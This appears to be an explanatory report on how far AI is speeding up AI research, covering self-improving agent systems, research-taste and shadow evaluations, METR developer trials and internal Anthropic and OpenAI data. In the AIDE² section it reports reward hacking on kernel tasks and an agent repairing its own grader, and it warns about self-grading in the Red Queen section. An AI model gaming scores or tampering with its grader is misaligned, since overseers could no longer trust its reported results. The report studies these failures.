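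An agent's programming score is also an imperfect guide to how well its descendants will do. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that instead chooses agents by the success of their whole line of descent. Another successor, the Mendel Gödel Machine, raised its score from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks it used for selection. The same harness gained 10 and 13.3 points on two other benchmarks, much less than its 42-point gain on the selection tasks.

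The Red Queen Gödel Machine improves its evaluators along with its agents, because a fixed test would become too easy. The researchers call the work preliminary, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026). The results also show the danger of letting a system grade itself. Its proof-writing agent beat a human-designed one when the scoring panel included the system's own grader, but only matched it, scoring 4.03 against 4.08, when that grader was left out.

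### One research agent improving another

The Darwin Gödel Machine improved agents that fix software, whereas AIDE², from the company Weco AI, improves agents that do AI research. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set up two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks such as training a model or improving another agent's prompts. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the results and rewrites the first agent's code.

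The inner agent gets one score while it works, and the outer loop evaluates it on held-out data. Every version has the same dollar budget for each task, so a version can't outperform the others just by spending more. The inner agent uses Gemini 3 Flash and the outer agent uses Claude Opus 4.7, and neither model's weights change.

In an eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The inner agent's average grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for AIDE-human, a production agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The starting agent was a pared-down version of an older Weco agent, so some of the gain may have only restored performance lost in the paring down.

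The run accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, but luck alone would produce about four. Two more runs accepted two and four. Srikanth and colleagues have stronger evidence from four benchmarks that were not used to choose the rewrites. The final agent matched or beat AIDE-human on all four, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the selection tests. However, an agent from about halfway through the run beat the final one on two of them, so the later rewrites did not help everywhere.

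The most useful changes seem to be in how the agent searches and what it remembers. The original agent always built on its best solution so far, while the final one divides its effort among five strategies and regularly tries a new strategy on the best solution. It also reads a short summary instead of its full history, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two benchmarks. When the researchers replayed the runs, they found that one change, a rule meant to avoid choosing a solution with a lucky score, had never affected a choice.

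The agent also repaired a faulty scoring program that crashed on every test case whenever one failed. This is good behaviour but slightly worrying, since an agent that can repair its own grader could presumably also tamper with it. The repair may also have raised the agent's grade without making it a better researcher.

Srikanth and colleagues measured cheating directly on a separate set of tasks, in which agents wrote faster kernels. An agent saw how fast its kernel ran in isolation, and the researchers then checked whether the speed-up survived in a real training program. The rate of reward hacking, meaning a better score without the intended benefit, fell from 55% (21 of 38 cases) for the original agent to 32% (12 of 38) for the final one. AIDE-human's rate was 39% (15 of 38), which is too close to the final agent's to rank the two on so few cases. The fall from 21 cases to 12 is more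 convincing and suggests that selecting for a higher score doesn't always lead to more cheating.

The main run was recursive only in a limited sense. AIDE-human made all 99 proposals, and each accepted rewrite became the next agent to be edited but never did the editing itself. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test, in which an improved agent takes over the outer loop. They started six new 50-step runs from the agent produced by rewrite 47. That agent also did the editing in three of the runs, and AIDE-human did it in the other three.

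The final grade averaged 0.780 with the improved agent as editor and 0.782 with AIDE-human. The improved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps and AIDE-human in about 40, but three runs each are too few to show whether this difference is real. The researchers call the result inconclusive. AIDE² produced a better research agent, but they have not shown that this agent is better at improving research agents.

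### Testing whether the improver got better

The gains from one round to the next can't show whether a system is getting better at finding improvements. In one system that trained models to read heart recordings, the average improvement on outside tests was 13.07 points in the first round, 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third. The system may well have stopped producing good ideas, but it might also have become better at finding improvements while fewer were left to find.

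The audit by Chen and colleagues recommends a swap test, which is what the ignition test was. Let g(s, I) be the average gain when improver I works on system s with a fixed budget. The later improver is better at improving s if

g(s, I_later) > g(s, I_earlier)

The earlier and later improvers have to start from the same system s. Suppose any improver would improve system A by 0.1 and system B by 0.8. If the earlier improver works on A and the later one on B, the later one will look far better even though the two are equally good.

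Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, of which 26 claim that the improver got better. Only four of those 26 tested this by comparing an earlier and a later improver on the same starting system with equal budgets. An AI assistant did much of the first reading for the audit and made many mistakes, but the count of four relies on a separate check by an independent coder.

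Three of the four studies found that the later improver did better. In MetaRSI, the original improver raised a system's score by 4.9 points, and the updated one raised an identical copy's score by 7.2 points. The evidence from MASS is weaker, because model judges graded its gains and its results were flat on two benchmarks that ran the code. In the fourth study, STOP, the improved improver helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, which suggests that a model must be capable enough to benefit from better instructions for making improvements.

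Such gains would speed up progress only if they continued over many rounds and grew faster than further improvements became harder to find. One study compared the improvers from five successive rounds on the same starting agent and found that later ones did better, but it did not report whether they had equal budgets. More rounds can also make results worse. On a benchmark in which agents improve training data, 78% of the searches that continued past their best result ended with a worse one.

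## Controlled tests of AI on research and software work

Automated search systems such as AIDE² are mostly compared with other programs. Estimating how much AI could speed up research also requires comparing it with people. Two tests from the second half of 2026 did this in very different ways, and their results seem to conflict.

### Choosing experiments on a fixed budget

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Their test gives a model a research task, so it measures how well the model chooses experiments and learns from them, but not how well it picks problems.

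The eight tasks are secret so that no model can train on them, but a similar task that wasn't used is public. In the public task, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and has to select 500 million to train a small model. The score is that model's loss on high-quality text, averaged over the languages. There are 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu, so the researcher has to decide how strictly to filter each language and how often to repeat the Zulu.

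The model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the program, ran it and reported the results without giving advice. The human experts directed the same agent, which was not told whether its instructions came from a person or a model. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip and 120 hours of elapsed time.

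Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, after 4 to 16 paid hours of reading about the field. The experts could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

The main measure is a compute multiplier:

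multiplier = expert's GPU hours to reach a score / model's GPU hours to reach the same score

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the time each took to reach the lower of the two final scores. If the expert finishes on 80 points after 40 hours and the model reaches 80 after 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model instead finishes on 60 after 40 hours, and the expert had reached 60 after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times on each task and took geometric means, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average out to 1.

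Comparing models directly with the experts works badly when the models are much weaker or stronger. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5.0, whichever is closest in time, and convert the result to the human scale. The table shows some of the results. In the last column, 0 is the score of a deliberately naive solution and 1 is the best expert's final score.

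| Model | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because this multiplier often differs between tasks by a factor of ten or more, and there are only eight tasks (seven for Opus 5.5, which refused one). Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single figure because the errors tend to push all the models' results in the same direction. The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, though the faster trend covers only about three doublings.

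Final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration. The two trends are compatible because scores tend to level off late in an attempt. If the last 20 hours of an expert's work add only a few points, a slightly better researcher can reach the expert's final score in half the time but finish only slightly ahead. The three-month figure therefore describes how fast models are getting better at saving compute, not how fast their results are improving.

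The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in one way, because it sets their average attempt against the best human attempt. Opus 5.5 also cost about $282 per attempt, while an expert cost $9,123, mostly in salary. But the experts were better at telling real improvements from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, which had a multiplier of 1.72, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

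### When a paper's authors grade the agent

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents much less guidance about what success would look like. They took the central question of an unpublished research paper, asked an agent to write its own paper on the same question, and had the original authors grade the result. In this method, which they call a shadow evaluation, the agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have spent months working on the question.

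They ran it on two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One, from a group including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, is about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other, from a group including researchers at the University of Toronto, is about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data differ from what the model has seen. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each paper, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 for its own running costs and a separate budget for experiments.

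The graders rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the paper on tables got a 1. The agent had tested its ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and its conclusions did not follow from the results. In the paper on tables, it tried a few warning signals, found that they didn't work and concluded that no signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both graders also found the writing very hard to follow, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

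The logs show that the agent working on the personas question planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, when its first method gave some positive results. Both agents started with their most ambitious ideas, dropped them after weak early tests and moved on to duller ones. Their AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, although both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

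The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines. People stepped in only for a fault in the surrounding software and other logistics. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The graders thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones, and found a few minor results interesting.

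Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether their setup was to blame for the earlier result. This agent did find a realistic dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its best candidate properly. It made no new contribution either.

### Whether the two tests conflict

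Opus 4.8 took both tests. In TasteVal, it matched the best experts' final scores and was nearly as efficient with compute, but in the other test it failed twice to write an acceptable paper. Since the same model produced both results, most of the difference must come from the tasks rather than the models.

A TasteVal researcher gets a reliable score after every experiment that produces a solution, and so can tell when an idea has failed and try something else. In a shadow evaluation, the agent has to decide what evidence would answer the question, whether a failed test refuted an idea or was too small, and when the work is good enough. Opus 4.8 made these decisions badly.

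Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation by hiding the scoring method on four of their tasks. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0, and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With so few tasks, the drops could be due to chance, and the experts had not had to work without scores. But the drops fit with METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when their work is graded as a whole instead of by an automatic check.

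Models also seem weaker at judging which research is worth doing, a skill TasteVal doesn't measure. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. The test measures agreement with experts' preferences, and experts can be wrong about which project will succeed.

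Originality is another possible explanation. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final solutions and found no component that was new to the literature. They found none in the human experts' solutions either, and most of the experts combined known methods. Experts and models could therefore do well on TasteVal without inventing anything, whereas a paper for a top conference has to contribute something new.

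The two tests also use different human standards. The TasteVal experts worked under the same limits as the models, but nobody gave a human researcher six days to answer the shadow questions, and the original authors had taken much longer. The rejections therefore don't show that the agents did worse than a person would have in the same time. However, the papers probably would have been rejected even with more time, since the agents used their resources badly and had some left over.

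Two rejections are also a very small sample. An agent that could write an acceptable paper three times in ten, the collaborators' median forecast beforehand, would still have about an even chance of failing twice. The low scores and similar mistakes are stronger evidence than the number of failures. However, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near.

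The results are therefore consistent. By mid-2026, a frontier model could direct experiments about as well as a good expert when someone else had chosen the problem and supplied a reliable way to score results, but it could not yet turn an open question into good research. The finding on open questions may already be out of date, since Opus 5.5 has a compute multiplier 2.7 times that of Opus 4.8. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, and if better experimental taste also helps with open questions, the scores should rise quickly.

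### Developers with and without AI

An AI that can't run a project alone might still speed up the people who do. The cleanest way to measure this is a randomized trial, in which chance decides whether a person may use AI on each task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports one such trial, run for METR. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. When they could use AI, most used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

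The tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts had predicted savings of 38 to 39%.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and often had to clean up the ones they kept. They also knew their projects so well that the AI had little to add. Earlier trials had found that developers finished 21 to 56% faster with AI, but those trials used artificial exercises, such as writing a very basic web server. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) notes that most studies of coding tools measure only speed or the amount of output, and that their results disagree.

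The 2025 result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have improved so much. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Start of trial | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
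| 10 of the same developers | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates point to a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. The estimates probably understate the speed-up, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had made this worse by cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. If AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 80% on the rest, and the developer submits only the first half, the measured saving will be 10%.

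Agents also made time harder to measure, since developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes newer models as causing "material acceleration". That is probably right, but it rests on interviews and the likely direction of the bias as much as on the measurements. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten most. The missing tasks may therefore matter, but the measured gain was modest even where developers were most hopeful.

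People's own estimates are much higher. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI made them three times as fast. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, they gave median answers of only 1.4 to 2 times. People can now quickly build things they would not have bothered to build before, such as an interactive dashboard for a small dataset. This work counts toward the speedup they report but adds little to the project.

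By comparison, an 18% saving in time makes a developer about 1.2 times as fast. The trial probably underestimates the gain because keen users of AI stayed away. The survey probably overestimates it, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied and keen users were probably more likely to do so. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. The gap of about 40 percentage points between perceived and measured speed-ups is a good reason not to take a reported threefold speed-up at face value, but subtracting it from the new estimates would be a mistake because nobody has measured whether it has persisted.

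### From single tasks to a research programme

A large speed-up on some tasks can leave the whole programme much less changed. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and everything else stays the same, the overall speed-up is

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

In a hypothetical project, 40% of the time goes to programming, 40% to experiments, and 20% to choosing problems and judging results. If programming becomes three times as fast and better choices make the experiments 2.3 times as fast, the project becomes about twice as fast. Even if programming and experiments took no time, it would be only five times as fast, because the remaining 20% would take as long as before. That 20% is the kind of work that went wrong in the shadow evaluations. For the same reason, the eightfold increase in code that Anthropic reports does not mean eight times as much research, as Kwa (2026) points out.

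The TasteVal multiplier may also change with scale, as the benefit of some algorithms does. Forty hours on one H100 provide around 10^20 FLOP, about a millionth of the 10^26 that Kaplan uses as his benchmark for recent Claude models. TasteVal allows only one experiment at a time, while a company can run thousands at once. A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time on the same chip, not needing half as many chips.

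Long programmes also run out of easy improvements. METR (2026) proposes measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become better value than the agent. It tested this measure on the NanoGPT speedrun contest, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The best agents' horizons were only in the low thousands of dollars, according to The Decoder, while people had put in an estimated $250,000 worth of work. Agents were good value for the first few improvements, but people were better value after that.

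The speedrun test included no model newer than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On four TasteVal tasks, Opus 5.5 outperformed the experts for less money throughout the range that Jaffe and Sherburn observed, so its horizon on those tasks must be beyond the budgets they tried. Repeating the speedrun test with Opus 5.5 would help show whether newer models can keep finding improvements after the easy ones are gone.

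A more direct test would have whole teams work with or without AI for months and compare what they discover. METR is considering a smaller step, randomizing developers instead of tasks. This would prevent developers from holding back the tasks best suited to AI, but half of them would have to give up AI entirely, and METR already struggles to find people willing to work without it half the time.

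## What has been observed inside AI companies

AI companies can log how their researchers use AI, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish the results. Most of Anthropic's figures come from the article *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). OpenAI published *Research acceleration* in September 2026 and a sequel with the same main title in November.

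| Company and date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 4 times | Median staff estimate of their own output with AI, compared with no AI |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 52 times | Speed-up of a small training program that Claude rewrote |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Share of merged code that Claude wrote |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |
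| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% | Share of research and development work that Claude leads |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Over $600 a day | Use of coding agents by the median researcher |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Over $7,000 a day | Use of coding agents at the 90th percentile of researchers |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | 3.1 days | Agent running time for each day of human work |

None of these figures shows how fast the models themselves are improving. METR tried to estimate that for Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

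### Code, tasks and experiments at Anthropic

Before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a few percent of the code that engineers merged into the company's shared codebase. That share has since risen to over 80%, which shows that engineers work very differently but not necessarily that they get more done. If an engineer spends an hour checking code that would have taken an hour to write, Claude's share goes up but the work isn't finished any sooner.

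The eightfold rise in merged code is better evidence that output grew, though Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. The company gives two baselines for the figure, 2024 in one passage and 2021 to 2025 in another. Output per engineer was flat until 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so the two baselines can't both give exactly eight, but the difference is probably small.

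Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Anthropic probably would not have assigned anyone to it for that long, so the fixes were useful but did not save four years of labor.

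The 52-fold speed-up comes from a test that Anthropic gives to each new model. Claude receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Claude is far better than people at this kind of task, but Anthropic does not train its real models 52 times as fast. Engineers at frontier companies have spent years removing waste from their training programs, so much less remains. For comparison, AlphaEvolve's faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

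Anthropic has less evidence about research judgement. In one project, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. A method scored 0% if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as it would when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Models also did well in TasteVal when they were given a problem and a score.

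Anthropic also collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It rated Opus 4.5's choice as better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. These figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had made mistakes. The improvement between the two models is more informative, since Anthropic tested both on the same moments.

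In September Anthropic tried to measure AI's role across its research and development as a whole. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, then sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on an Epoch AI scale that runs from no involvement to full autonomy. Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading roughly means doing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

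The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may exaggerate the change. If Claude fell just short of leading many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have let it lead a large number of them. Claude also did the rating, so any tendency to overrate its own role would raise the figure. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog has a more basic objection to measuring the share of work that AI does: AI changes what work a company does. If staff begin asking Claude for hundreds of dashboards that nobody used to make, its share goes up even if people still do all their old tasks themselves.

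### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI values its researchers' use of agents at the prices that outside customers pay. At those prices, use worth $600 a day comes to $150,000 over 250 working days, and $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million. Median use in the research department grew 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, according to OpenAI's count of the tokens that agents produced. By November, the heaviest users had reached as much as $23,000 a day, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Researchers evidently find agents worth running when their employer pays. But agent use is an input to research, and it could grow 56-fold while research sped up only slightly.

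The same applies to running time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that an average of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday is 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight hours of human work. This doesn't mean anyone is 3.1 times as productive, because three agents that all fail at the same task add three times as much to the total as one agent that fails.

OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments, reaching a record number per active experimenter in August 2026. But OpenAI's compute had also grown, so they might have run more even without agents. A smaller change, in the office hours that several teams held for colleagues whose experiments had broken, is easier to interpret. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Agents seem to have taken over much of this troubleshooting, which had been slowing researchers down.

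Agents still need a lot of supervision on longer tasks. According to OpenAI's September figures, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Udinmwen reports that in November, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model.

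*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses these internal data to criticize forecasts based on benchmarks. Naam compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time in real research with the length predicted from the same models' ECI scores. The predicted length is 33 times the real one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. Some of the gap may come from the prediction, which converts one benchmark score into another, and some may come from researchers saving their hardest problems for agents. But the gap is very large, and it is consistent with METR's finding that agents do worse on messy tasks.

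High-level planning accounts for a minimal share of the tokens that OpenAI's agents produce. That share would be small even if agents made many of the plans, because making a decision takes far fewer tokens than writing a program. Stronger evidence that people still do high-level planning is OpenAI's statement that they set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

### From more code to faster research

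Suppose an engineer spends half of a 40-hour week coding and the rest deciding what to build, reviewing it and interpreting the results. If AI reduces the coding time to zero, the same work takes 20 hours, so the engineer becomes at most twice as productive.

This engineer would merge twice as much code as before. If the actual increase is eightfold, something else must explain the other three quarters of the code. Perhaps the engineer builds things that weren't worth building before, spends less time thinking about each line, or accepts code that is longer than necessary. Ryan Greenblatt made a similar point on Redwood Research's blog. He guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of code with very little value.

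Thomas Kwa of METR is more optimistic and thinks AI has plausibly made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. With diminishing returns, a much larger increase in code can produce a gain of this size. Suppose the second batch of code is worth half as much as the first, the third is worth a third as much as the first, and so on. Eight batches are then worth 2.7 times as much as one.

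The limit of two in the example doesn't rule this out, because it applies only if the engineer keeps doing the same mix of work, and faster coding can change that mix. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. A researcher who can test ten ideas may not need to spend a week working out which is best, but the ten experiments still need compute and may all fail.

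Evidence from ordinary software suggests that much of the extra code does not lead to more finished software. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) cites research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who found that AI raised the number of lines of code more than tenfold but the number of software releases far less. Releases are also an imperfect measure, since one release can contain many improvements. But they are closer than lines of code to what users want, just as a better model is closer than lines of code to what Anthropic wants.

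### How far to trust staff surveys

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview, compared with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower but finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster. By October, staff who answered informal Slack polls said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

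In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt takes the fourfold figure literally and imagines a company whose employees have no AI but do everything four times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing. If Anthropic would be just as happy with that as with its current AI, then AI speeds up its labour fourfold. He thinks this is very unlikely. He also guesses that labour would have to become about five times as fast to double the overall pace of progress, because faster employees would still have to share the same computers.

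METR has reason to distrust surveys, because developers in its 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. METR also found serious problems with a survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 report on the dangers of its own models. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest answer available was a chance of under 50%. All 16 employees could have chosen that answer while believing the chance was 40%.

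Five of the 16 originally gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, and four then chose the lowest option. METR notes in its review summary that the fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic had counted that person as a no. Anthropic also told employees at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs in deciding whether to rule out a dangerous level of ability. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research, but based this conclusion on other evidence.

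The surveys may therefore be wrong in opposite directions. Employees asked how much faster AI makes them may give too large a number, while those answering a survey designed to rule out a danger may be too reassuring. Even honest employees could make these errors, because they have to imagine how they would have done the same work without AI, or what a model could do with tools that nobody has built yet.

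In its review, METR also objected to using full automation as the warning sign. If AI did all the programming, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously before AI had replaced any researchers. Detecting this speed-up requires measuring the pace of progress directly.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

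METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the assessment team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is the AECI. METR had scores for unreleased Anthropic models and dated each model by the day most Anthropic staff got access to it. It found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

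The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The method matters at least as much, because nobody knows exactly how much harder one task is than another. The harder the hardest tasks are assumed to be relative to the rest, the faster recent progress looks, because solving a few more of them counts as a bigger step. METR's alternative analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Anthropic's models also get nearly everything right on more and more of the benchmarks, which leaves fewer tasks for distinguishing between them.

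When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later speed-up look too large. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which could make the wider comparison misleading instead.

A simpler possible explanation is that Anthropic was partly catching up. If it got large-scale RL working later than OpenAI, as nostalgebraist suspects, some of the 1.9 comes from a change that its rivals had already made. METR itself lists an unusually slow earlier period as a reason the true acceleration might be smaller. The 1.4 figure therefore seems a better guide to how much the frontier has sped up, while 1.9 seems a better guide to how much Anthropic has.

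### The evidence that Anthropic withheld

METR based its overall judgement on more than the AECI, but outsiders can't check the other evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which may be the most useful numbers because the public estimates are so uncertain.

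Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers speed up. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that he had reached many of the same conclusions, and that AI does make Anthropic's research faster, though it is hard to determine by how much. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a list of its most effective methods would be valuable to any rival. But a company that wanted to hide something could give the same reason, and readers can't tell the two cases apart.

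METR disclosed several other weaknesses. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its compute between safety work and improving its models. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Its openness about these weaknesses is a reason to trust it more.

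The assessment also showed how much can depend on wording. Anthropic stated in its August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

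METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but says these models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What caused the acceleration

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, then on a simple reading AI added 0.8 and everything else added 0.2. METR stresses that this is uncertain, and Anthropic staff disagreed on how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also believes that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

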